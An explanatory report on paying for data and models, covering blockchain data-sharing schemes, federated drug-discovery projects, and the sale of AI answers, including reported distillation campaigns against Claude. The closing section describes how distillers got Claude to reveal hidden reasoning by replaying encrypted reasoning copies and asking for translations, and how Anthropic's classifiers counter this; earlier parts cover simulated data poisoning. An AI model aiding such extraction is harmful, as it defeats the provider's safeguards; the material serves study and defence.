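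Under this scheme, contributors profit only from deposits that others have lost, not from the value of their data. The FAQ for Microsoft's project, now called *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain*, explains that if nobody submits bad data, contributors just get their deposits back. They would still have paid transaction fees, so a hospital that had spent money collecting records would make a loss.

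The scheme also treats any disagreement with the model as an error. Harris and Waggoner recommend it for data whose labels people generally agree on, and warn that contributors could lose money on an ambiguous review such as "The movie is okay". Hospital readmissions are a much worse fit because they depend partly on chance. If no patient's predicted risk is above one-half, the most accurate yes-or-no model answers "no" for everybody, and a hospital loses its deposit on each record of a patient who was readmitted. In the market that Waggoner designed earlier with Frongillo and Abernethy, these surprising records would have produced the largest trades.

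Contributors therefore have a reason to submit only data that match the model's existing predictions, as Harris and Waggoner acknowledge. Such data are almost certain to earn a refund and a point, and more points bring a larger share of other people's deposits. The contract could reject examples too similar to earlier ones, but that would not make anyone submit the unusual cases that would improve the model most.

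### Costs and simulated attacks

Ethereum measures computing work in units called gas, and the fee is the amount of gas multiplied by its current price. Harris and Waggoner measured the gas needed for a perceptron, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word in a film review and uses the total to predict whether the review is positive. Their model used 100 common words. The last column below shows the fees for the same amounts of gas at the gas price and exchange rate in CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained*.

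| Action | Gas | Cost in May 2019 | Cost in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the model on the blockchain | 3,845,840 | $4.06 | about $0.40 |
| Add a 15-word example, model agrees with its label | 177,693 | $0.19 | about $0.02 |
| Add a 15-word example, model disagrees | 249,037 | $0.26 | about $0.03 |

The last action costs more because a perceptron changes its weights only when its prediction differs from the label. At these prices, fees would deter few spammers and no one with useful data, so the deposits have to deter spam.

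Harris and Waggoner tested the deposit, refund and take scheme in a simulation with a larger perceptron that used 1,000 words. They trained it on 8% of a collection of film reviews, and two simulated contributors, one honest and one hostile, submitted the rest. The hostile contributor was willing to spend about twice as much on deposits as the honest one, but submitted only about a sixth as often. The model stayed accurate and the honest contributor made a profit.

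Harris then compared three kinds of model on film reviews, fake news and exercise records, where the task was to tell running from cycling. An honest contributor and a hostile one each started with 10,000 units of money. The honest one submitted about every ten minutes and almost always gave the right label, while the hostile one submitted about once an hour and always gave the wrong label. They could claim refunds after one day and any leftover deposits after nine days. The costs below are for putting the fake-news model on the blockchain, at September 2020 prices.

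| Model | How it classifies an example | Cost | Accuracy during the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Counts how often each feature occurs with each label | about $83 | Held up on all three datasets |
| Nearest centroid | Finds the label whose average example is closest | about $100 | Held up on all three datasets |
| Perceptron | Adds up weights | $46 | Fell sharply several times on exercise records, then recovered |

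The honest contributor made money and the hostile one lost money in every combination. The perceptron was the cheapest model to set up, but its accuracy sometimes dropped. Refunds depend on the model's predictions at the time, so honest contributors can lose deposits on correct data while the model is wrong.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions favoured the honest contributor. There were roughly six correct examples for every false one, and the attacker flipped every label and never changed tactics. The honest contributor also checked the model's accuracy on a test set before submitting, although the scheme is meant for cases where the contract has no test set. Harris suggests that users could keep private test sets.

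Harris and Waggoner accept that a rich and determined attacker could corrupt the model, but argue that the attack would be expensive and that users could go back to an earlier version, since the blockchain keeps every version. Going back would restore the predictions but not the deposits that honest contributors had lost in the meantime. Harris leaves open how much honest contributors would have to spend to stop a much richer attacker.

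### Private data and large models

Harris and Waggoner recommend their system only for data that can safely become public, such as a request to a digital assistant for tomorrow's weather, which rules out patient records. They suggest that contributors could later send changes to the model instead of data, but such changes can reveal the records they were computed from, and a hospital could never withdraw the changes from a public blockchain. The bounty scheme would also make public the patient records that the sponsor uses for testing.

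The cost of storage is the other limit. Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018) calculated in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* that storing MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of about 12 megabytes, would cost 275 ether, Ethereum's currency. That was about $302,500 in January 2018. At CoinLab's November 2026 prices it would be about $7,200, which is still expensive for such a small dataset.

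Small models fit easily on a blockchain. *ML2SC* (Li, Vott and Krishnamachari, 2024) presents a program that translates small neural networks into smart contracts. On 50 test cases from a heart-attack dataset, the contracts were exactly as accurate as the original networks. Uploading each weight took about 22,500 gas, so uploading the 21 numbers in the hospitals' readmission model would cost about five cents at November 2026 prices.

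A language model with 7 billion weights would need about 158 trillion gas at the same rate. Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* gives the current limit as 60 million gas per block. The upload would therefore fill every block for a year and cost more than $16 million. Developers are considering a limit of up to 200 million, which would cut the time to less than four months. Better compression could reduce these figures, but not by enough to make it practical to store such a model on a public blockchain.

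### Earlier designs that kept a price

Two systems from 2018 had already combined machine learning with blockchains, and both put a price on models. In DanKu, by Kurtulmus and Daniel, an organiser offers a reward for a trained model. The organiser divides a dataset into groups and publishes their hashes, and a smart contract randomly chooses which groups to use for training. Contestants download the training groups and submit models. The organiser then reveals the remaining groups as a test set, and the contract pays whoever submitted the best model. If the organiser never reveals the test set, the contract scores the models on the training data so that someone still gets paid.

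The organiser could try to influence the random choice. Kurtulmus and Daniel calculate that an organiser with five attempts is certain to get its preferred split if there are only five groups, but has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance if there are 30. Harris and Waggoner adapted this way of committing to data for their bounty scheme.

A DanKu organiser pays only for the work of training. Everyone can see the submitted models, so the organiser's competitors can use the model it buys for free. Harris and Waggoner's main complaint was instead that nobody can keep improving a DanKu model once it has been submitted.

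Algorithmia, the start-up where Kurtulmus and Daniel worked, tested DanKu with a contest to predict US counties' 2016 votes from their latitude and longitude. GeekWire reported that the winning model was 83% accurate and that the winner had to keep the neural network small to fit the blockchain's limits. Donald Trump carried more than four-fifths of US counties, so always predicting "Republican" would have been about as accurate. The contest showed that a contract could test and pay for a stranger's model, but it did not show that a contract could attract a good one.

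DInEMMo, the other 2018 system, is a marketplace that charges for access to models. *Blockchain as an Enabler for Transfer Learning in Smart Environments* (2022) describes it as rewarding both the people who create models and those who improve them. Harris and Waggoner objected that charging for access shuts out anyone who cannot pay. Unlike their system, though, DInEMMo gives contributors an income that grows with a model's use. Three hospitals deciding whether to pay to clean up their records would probably prefer DInEMMo's terms.

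### What became of the project

The project appears to be maintained but no longer developed as research. Microsoft's page for it lists only the 2019 and 2020 papers. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded a change to the code in March 2025 and listed the repository as not archived. The project's FAQ still quotes fees from July 2019 and says Ethereum is moving to a new way of checking transactions, a change that happened in 2022. Both papers rely on simulations and fee measurements, so they offer no evidence of how many real people would contribute.

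*On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes the closest later system. Its shared model is trained to detect transactions that steal money from financial services built on smart contracts. Training takes place on a second, cheaper blockchain linked to Ethereum. The contract accepts an update only if it improves at least one of four measures of accuracy on a public test set and worsens none. Contributors lose their stake if their update fails this test and earn a reward that grows with the improvement if it passes. Participants can also vote to undo a harmful update or change the test set.

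These changes address several earlier weaknesses. Contributors can profit from data that the model predicts poorly, and privacy matters much less because the transactions are already public. Anyone can still use the model for free on their own machine, while running the simplest version in a smart contract costs about $0.18. The best version detected over 97% of attacks that were not in its training data.

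Alhaidari and colleagues also tested the system with hostile contributions half the size of the training data. Accuracy was steadier with the acceptance rule, and some simple models did very badly without it. However, they measured accuracy on the same test set that the rule used, so no accepted update could have lowered the scores. Contributors can also see that test set and could tailor their data to it.

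Other designers kept the blockchain for payments but moved the data or the models elsewhere, and several brought back prices. *Golden Grain* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2020) sells whole models and tests them on trusted hardware, which keeps the heavy computation off the blockchain. *PredictChain* (2023) pays for the use of datasets and charges for queries, the practice that Harris and Waggoner wanted to replace. *D2M* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines bidding on a blockchain with federated learning, so the data stay private. *DeRelayL* (2026) publishes deposits and test data but only hashes of the encrypted models.

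Networks that pay contributors in their own tokens are already operating, but research prototypes have been less exposed to people who could profit by cheating. *AIArena* (2024), which trains models on contributors' devices, ran on a test version of a blockchain. The payment system in *MAGNET* (2026) passed its software tests but has not yet run on a public network with hostile participants.

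## Case reports from projects where data or models stay private

Harris and Waggoner gave up privacy so that anyone could use their model. Other projects keep the data or the models private, and some have run long enough to show who takes part and what participants gain.

| Project | What stays private | What participants send | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerai | The meaning of Numerai's market data, and contributors' models | Predictions about shares | Tokens, or the loss of tokens they staked |
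| Bittensor | Contributors' models | Answers, and scores for other people's answers | New tokens |
| MELLODDY | Ten drug companies' test results | Encrypted model updates | A better model |
| Lilly TuneLab | Lilly's data and biotech firms' data | Model updates | Use of Lilly's models |
| AI Structural Biology Network | Drug companies' protein structures | Model updates | A jointly owned model |
| FlexOlmo | Text collections, in a simulation | Separately trained modules | Nothing, since the researchers played every part |

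### Numerai

Numerai is a hedge fund that gives away disguised market data. Anyone can download the data, train a model on their own computer and send back predictions about how shares will perform. The fund combines these into one prediction, the Meta Model, and trades on it. Contributors can't trade on their own predictions as long as they can't tell which company a row of numbers describes, so the fund loses little by handing out the data.

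Soon after the launch in December 2015, Numerai's *Encrypted Data For Efficient Markets* said the data was disguised with "structure-preserving encryption". It cited a homomorphic scheme, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and simpler schemes that hide numbers but keep their order. Homomorphic encryption doesn't fit how contributors used the data. They ran ordinary machine-learning programs, which have to compare numbers and check whether the error is falling. Under homomorphic encryption, only the holder of the key could have read the results of either step.

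The format of later releases rules out homomorphic encryption. *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024) reports that the July 2024 data came only as int8 files, in which each value is a whole number between −128 and 127. A homomorphically encrypted number takes up far more space. The format would suit a much simpler disguise, in which Numerai removes the names of companies and measurements and replaces each value with a rough rank. That may be enough to stop a contributor from trading on the data, but someone who already owned similar data might be able to match the columns and undo the disguise.

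Contributors are paid through stakes in Numerai's own token, NMR. Numerai's *Staking* gives the rule for rounds from 6 November 2026:

return on stake = 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC.

NCORR measures how well the predictions match what the shares did over 60 days, and NMMC measures how much the predictions add to the Meta Model. Suppose two contributors each stake 100 NMR and score 0.02 on NCORR. The one who scores 0.01 on NMMC earns 48 NMR, while the one who scores −0.01 loses 16 NMR despite being just as accurate. Numerai destroys the tokens that contributors lose, so it doesn't profit directly from their losses.

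Contributors can lose at most their stake and gain at most twice their stake, so Numerai can owe no more than twice the total staked in a round. However, the uneven limits favour gamblers. A contributor whose return before the limits was equally likely to be +200% or −200% would gain 200% or lose 100%, and so make an average profit of 50% without any skill. A return of 200% requires a score of 0.05 on both measures, so this flaw matters only if contributors can reach scores that extreme. Numerai also planned, from 14 November, to cut payouts for models with high "churn", a measure of how much their predictions change. At a churn of 0.2, a contributor would keep about 54% of a positive payout.

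Contributors have argued about the weight on NMMC. When Numerai brought back an earlier version of the measure in January 2024, one contributor objected in the forum thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024* that if the Meta Model became perfect, nobody could add to it, so everyone would score zero, including the people who had built it. Another replied that past payouts might already have paid for that work. Leave-one-out payments have the same problem with identical records. Numerai still weights added value four times as heavily as accuracy, as it did in 2024.

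Unlike most data markets, Numerai has a steady supply of test data that contributors can't easily falsify, because every prediction can be checked against share prices within 60 days. Numerai still calculates the scores itself, and the smart contract that holds and pays out the stakes relies on the results it posts.

Numerai also runs Signals, a tournament that is closer to the hospitals' situation because contributors bring their own data. They send in only the signals they derive from it, and the fund uses only those they have staked money on. Gains and losses are limited to 3.5% of the stake.

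Numerai's published results show that people will work on disguised data for a chance of payment, but not how much their predictions add to the fund's returns. In its first month, Numerai received 10,292 sets of predictions from users in 103 countries, and a graduate student in Bangalore beat the founder's model within ten days. The founder also wrote that an earlier model of his had invested about $50 million and clearly outperformed the market, but he built that model before outsiders had contributed.

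### Bittensor

Bittensor uses its own token, TAO, to pay for answers from AI models. It consists of "subnets", each a separate market for one task, such as answering text prompts or translating. Miners run the models and send answers, and validators score them. In the period that researchers have studied, miners and validators each received 41% of the new tokens and the subnet's creator received 18%. The network created these tokens itself, so the payments aren't evidence that any customer would have paid for the answers.

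The network has no test set. It combines the validators' scores by taking a median weighted by stake and reducing scores far out of line with it. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake and give a miner 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The weighted median is 0.2, because the first validator holds more than half the stake, and the network reduces the other two scores to match. Validators also earn more when they agree with the median, which gives them a reason to copy each other's scores instead of checking the answers.

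How well Bittensor's scoring works depends on who holds the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 accounts on all 64 active subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake and collected about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, a group of fewer than 1% of the accounts held a majority of the stake and could have decided the scores. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

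Lui and Sun then correlated rewards with stake and with the network's own measures of performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Correlation between | Miners | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.50–0.80 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Performance and reward | 0.10–0.30 | about 0.50 |
| Stake and performance | about 0 | 0.45–0.65 |

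Performance accounted for 1% to 9% of the variation in miners' rewards. Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives the rewards. That is the natural reading for validators, whose stake counts directly in the formula. It is less certain for miners, because a miner who left its earnings in its account would build up a large stake even if stake had no effect on rewards.

The performance measures are also weak evidence of quality. A miner's score reflects what validators thought of its answers, and a validator's score reflects how closely it agreed with other validators. Lui and Sun did not check whether the answers were good. They work for FLock.io, which runs a rival platform for decentralised AI, but they used public records that others can check.

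The Bittensor study proposes giving performance more weight in the rewards and capping the stake that counts for any one account at the 88th percentile. On past data, the cap increased the number of accounts needed for a majority. A large holder could avoid the cap by splitting the stake among many accounts, just as sellers in an anonymous market can use many accounts to sell copies of the same data. On 13 February 2025, the day after the study's data end, Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures describe the earlier system.

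### MELLODDY

From 2019 to 2022, ten competing drug companies trained a model together in a project called MELLODDY, with a European grant. Each held decades of assay results, which are laboratory measurements of what a chemical compound does, such as whether it blocks a protein or is toxic. The companies treat these results as trade secrets because patents don't yet protect most of them. The combined data covered more than 21 million compounds and 40,000 assays.

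*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies divided the model in two. They used federated learning to train a shared part, which learned a general description of each compound. Each company also kept a private part, which turned that description into predictions for its own assays. Secure aggregation hid each company's updates, and in this version the central server couldn't read the total of those updates either. The companies didn't have to tell each other which assays they ran.

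The companies needed this protection because, in tests, an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a compound was in its data, which could reveal what the company was working on. With the updates added together, a rival might still learn that somebody had tested the compound, but not who. But if a company left halfway through, a rival could compare the model before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. They rejected differential privacy because it made the model too inaccurate.

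All ten companies ended up with better models than they could train alone. The gains were typically 4% for classifying compounds as active or inactive and 2% for estimating how active they were. Both percentages are shares of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the companies' starting scores for classification as 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. A 4% gain would raise a score of 0.70 to 0.712.

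The companies could also make confident predictions for more compounds, typically about 10% more by the same kind of measure. A former colleague of the project's leader points out in *Paper comment* (2023) that even half that gain would cover 55,000 more compounds in a collection of a million. Most of the additional predictions, though, were that a compound would be inactive, which helps a company rule out compounds more than find a drug. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports markedly larger gains for assays that test safety and how the body processes a drug. It also reports diminishing returns from adding more data.

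The participants made these measurements themselves by comparing the joint model with their own models on data they had kept out of training. An outside firm audited the platform's security, but not the gains. Computing in the third year cost $1.189 million, or about $119,000 per company, not counting staff. That is a small amount for a large drug company to pay, even for a small improvement.

No company was paid for its data. Each company's reward was the improvement in its own model, which tended to favour those that contributed least. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026). The companies that gained most could in principle have compensated those that contributed most, but secure aggregation hid each company's contribution. Oldenhof and colleagues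 describe ways of scoring contributions privately as largely unexplored.

### Lilly TuneLab

In September 2025, Eli Lilly opened some of its drug-discovery models to small biotech companies through its TuneLab platform. In return, the companies help train the models. Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform* (2025) puts the research investment behind the models at more than $1 billion. A third party hosts the platform, which uses federated learning, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*.

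Members trade experimental results for models instead of paying money. This suits start-ups that have results but little cash, and nobody has to work out what a set of results is worth in dollars. But if every member gets the same models, a company with results for 50 compounds contributes far less than one with results for 50,000. A buyer without useful data has nothing to trade. The clinic in the hospital example has seen too few heart-failure patients to offer much, so it couldn't join on these terms even if it had the money.

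Lilly handles the risk of unequal contributions by choosing its partners. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies had applied by April 2026, and that Lilly had admitted about 50 after interviews that assessed the rigour of their science. Insider Monkey's *Twist Bioscience (TWST) Expands AI Drug Discovery Exposure With Lilly TuneLab Partnership* describes one of the later deals. Interviews can screen out careless laboratories, but they can't measure how much a company's data improve a model. The number of applicants shows strong demand for Lilly's models, but not whether the contributions have improved them. That information is needed to judge whether Lilly is getting a fair return.

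### The AI Structural Biology Network

Nine drug companies have formed a consortium, the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, to train models that predict the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Apheris, a Berlin company, supplies the software and organises the contracts. The public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. The companies have many more such structures in their own files.

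In the network's first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used federated learning on Apheris's software to adapt OpenFold3, a public model. Apheris's *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the companies used more than 20,000 private structures and finished in under ten weeks. On 1,056 private structures kept out of training, the joint model placed the drug molecule accurately about 10 percentage points more often than the best public model tested.

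This looks much better than MELLODDY's result, but the comparisons differ. MELLODDY compared the joint model with what each company could do alone. The 10-point gain here is over a public model that had no private data, so companies would have got some of it from their own data without collaborating. Apheris also says that the joint model beat every model trained on a single company's data, which is the relevant test of whether sharing helped, but its headline figures don't include the size of that lead. The test structures came from the same five companies, and Apheris, which reported the results, sells the system.

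Members receive the model and own its weights under a contract. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the training would improve the public version of OpenFold3. Under the network's terms, that would require the members to agree to release the weights.

Four companies are now working on a second model, AISB Bind, which will predict how tightly small molecules attach to proteins. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson took part in the first project, and AstraZeneca, which took part in MELLODDY, is new. The three returning companies' decision to continue is better evidence of value than the accuracy figures alone, because they have seen the first model and are committing more data and staff time. Apheris has also launched Apheris Foundry, a product that lets a company adapt such models within its own systems.

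### FlexOlmo

In MELLODDY and the AISB Network, the partners' updates are mixed in the same weights, so a company that leaves can't withdraw its contribution. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that keeps the contributions separate. The team was led from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle.

Each data holder starts with the same public model, adds a module and trains only that module on its own data. It then sends the module, but not the data, to whoever runs the combined model. A component called the router selects which modules process each piece of text. The data holders can train at different times and don't have to exchange updates during training.

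The researchers tested the design with a public model and seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts. All of them were data the researchers already had, so the test shows how the method performs but not whether real publishers or hospitals would take part. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Test | Public model | Best single module for the subject | FlexOlmo |
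|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

The last row compares FlexOlmo with the mathematics module, which had the highest average of the seven. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the rise from 42.4 to 52.4 is about 24%. Most of that rise comes from mathematics and programming, where the public model could do almost nothing.

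Keeping the data apart lowered performance moderately. In a smaller version with three private collections, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary model trained on all the same data together, using twice as much computing, averaged 51.5. When the ordinary model used the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo and half the data, it averaged 46.3.

A data holder withdraws by having its module removed. Removing the news module required no retraining, and it made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on anything else. But the operator still has to delete the module, and anyone who copied it earlier can keep using it, so a data holder who wants to be able to leave also needs a contract.

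The modules can also reveal some of their training data. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and asked it to continue each one ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt matched the original by at least 90%.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on them | 0.1% |
| Model trained on mathematics alone | 1.6% |
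| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |

The 0.1% came from text that anyone could have predicted. The researchers chose the mathematics collection because it was the smallest and the model had gone through it three times, so they expect other collections to leak less. Even so, 0.7% of 10,000 patient notes would be 70 notes, and a determined attacker could make more than ten attempts. Shi and colleagues recommend training the modules with differential privacy if the data are sensitive. They didn't test how much this would reduce accuracy, and MELLODDY's researchers had found the loss unacceptable for their own model.

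FlexOlmo has no payment rule, but its design would make one easier to add. An operator could switch off each module and measure the change in loss without retraining. For three hospitals, the operator could calculate exact Shapley values by running the test set once for each of the eight combinations of modules. However, the payments would reward a well-trained module as much as good data.

### Payment rules, contracts and missing failures

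Numerai and Bittensor rely on payment rules because they accept strangers, whom they can't interview or easily sue. Judging by their records, the source of the scores seems to matter more than whether participants put up stakes. Numerai can wait for share prices and score predictions against them, while Bittensor's validators mostly judge each other's opinions, and a few large holders can dominate the result. Both projects pay for predictions or answers, but neither pays a data holder for records that improve somebody else's model, which is what most of the theorems are about.

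The drug companies rely on contracts, audits and knowing one another. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a MELLODDY partner had no real incentive to submit false data, since doing so could damage its own model more than the others'. That argument works when every contributor also wants to use the resulting model. It would apply to three hospitals that train a model for their own patients, but it is weaker when most of the benefit comes from selling predictions to a clinic. A hospital that cared only about its share of the fees could save money by preparing its records carelessly.

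The AISB Network's terms are probably the closest precedent for how the hospitals could train a model. They could agree on a joint project, keep the records on their own computers and own the weights together. They would have to work out for themselves how to sell predictions, because none of the drug companies' projects sells single predictions to outsiders.

The cases also make such projects seem to succeed more often than they do. A collaboration that collapses during legal negotiations seldom produces a paper, and *Paper comment* reports that even MELLODDY had a painful start. MELLODDY had public money and ten companies that could afford specialists, and TuneLab has rejected or not yet admitted more than nine in ten applicants. Results from such partners may not apply to a small hospital with untidy records.

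Some participants are also looking for alternatives. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that it might be better for companies to generate new data together and make them public than to build more complex federated systems. His company has joined AISB Bind and also Ligand-AI, which is doing this for proteins and small molecules. He thinks the old data cover too narrow a range of molecules, and that no method of sharing them privately can supply the results of experiments that nobody has done.

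## The record of selling AI answers and content by use

None of the drug companies' projects sells single predictions to outsiders, but makers of large language models sell answers to anyone who accepts their terms. Their experience is the closest thing to a market record of selling predictions by the query. Most of the evidence comes from the sellers themselves, especially Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

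### What a buyer of answers pays for

Business customers usually buy answers through an API, a connection that lets their software send questions to the seller's computers. Most sellers charge by the token, and the bill can include reasoning that the buyer never sees.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, buyers pay for Claude's reasoning at the output rate, but no setting lets them see the original text. They can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest models don't show one by default. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way, so the number of tokens billed doesn't match the number buyers see.

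If a clinic orders a 300-token report on a patient at $10 per million tokens, and the model reasons for 2,000 tokens first, the clinic pays 2.3 cents, of which 0.3 cents is for text it can read. A seller could overstate the number of reasoning tokens without misreporting how words were split into tokens, because the clinic can't see the reasoning to check the count. There is no sign that Anthropic miscounts. The clinic can cap the total tokens per answer, but it can't turn off reasoning in several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

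The terms also restrict what buyers do with the answers. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's answers without permission, and its commercial terms forbid using the service to build a competing product. Under the first rule, a clinic would need permission to train even a small readmission model on Claude's answers, although the model would not compete with Anthropic.

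Sellers struggle to enforce these terms, and an honest buyer can hardly prove that it has obeyed them. On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said that the company trained no models, and guessed that the accusation came from automated tests that the company reran whenever it changed its AI settings. KIberblick stresses that nothing supports the story. The user did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. But the difficulty is real, because companies send thousands of similar questions both when they test their software and when they collect training data.

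### Reported distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

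In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers, so that it could train its own model to produce answers that scored well. Hiding the reasoning does not prevent this second use, because the grade is what the buyer paid for. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

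Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table omits the seventh, SenseTime, because Anthropic gives no count for it. All the figures are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
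| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |

Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy customer-service program could produce as many, so volume alone would not have exposed any single account. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a much lower figure, so either the campaign grew quickly or the earlier count missed much of it.

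The totals also combine different activities, so not every exchange in the table is an answer that a rival trained on. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers its answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of these for training.

Anthropic is confident about who was responsible. In February it cited matching internet addresses, account details that fitted the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and neither of Anthropic's statements includes a reply from a company it accuses. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much Claude's answers helped. Finding out would require training the same model with and without them, and only Alibaba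 could do this for its own models.

### The government advisory

In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

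The advisory covers more sellers than Anthropic's reports do, but it may not be fully independent of them, because Anthropic shares technical evidence with the authorities. Some of its details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so the entry can be right only if it refers to later versions and a later date. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and adapt, so learning from it requires no unauthorized access.

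### Distillation as ordinary practice

Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that leading companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. On this view, the objection is to distilling a model without permission.

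LawAI, a legal research group, would narrow the objection further by aiming policy at illegitimate access to models. It argues that badly aimed rules on distillation could harm Americans and distort an open and competitive market. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes training on some of Claude's outputs as an obvious experiment for a rival. It expected Claude's advantage in teaching agentic tasks, which a model completes in a series of steps using software tools, to shrink within months.

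Much of what Anthropic describes would be wrong even if nobody had trained a model on the answers. The resellers used stolen credit cards and API keys, and the keys' owners were among the victims. If a customer pays under its own name and then trains a model on the answers it bought, the case against it is mainly a matter of contract. A clinic that copied the three hospitals' model would be in that position. The hospitals would know whom to sue, whereas Anthropic does not know this for most of the 24,000 accounts it describes.

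### Anthropic's defences

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The defences focus on Claude's reasoning because distillers value it more than the final answers.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes how Anthropic measured what the reasoning is worth as training data. Anthropic trained student models on records from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software. The student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%. The one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so it failed about 44% more of the tasks, though it still completed most of them. 许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much the summaries taught it. In the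 laboratory tests on smaller models, removing the reasoning reduced performance far more, though it may also have spoiled the solutions.

Distillers found a way to recover the original text behind the summaries. Each answer comes with a copy of the reasoning, encrypted so that the buyer can't read it. The buyer's software sends the copy back with its next message so that Claude can read it and continue its reasoning. Moonshot saved these copies, opened new conversations and got Claude to write out their contents. Another company asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One company ran over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

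Anthropic now defends the reasoning in three ways:

- **Checking the conversation.** Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API compares the earlier messages, instructions and tools with those that produced the reasoning. If they have changed, it returns an error, or it discards the reasoning if the buyer has chosen that option. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it.
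- **Blocking suspicious requests.** A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest requests.
- **Making attempts expensive.** Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

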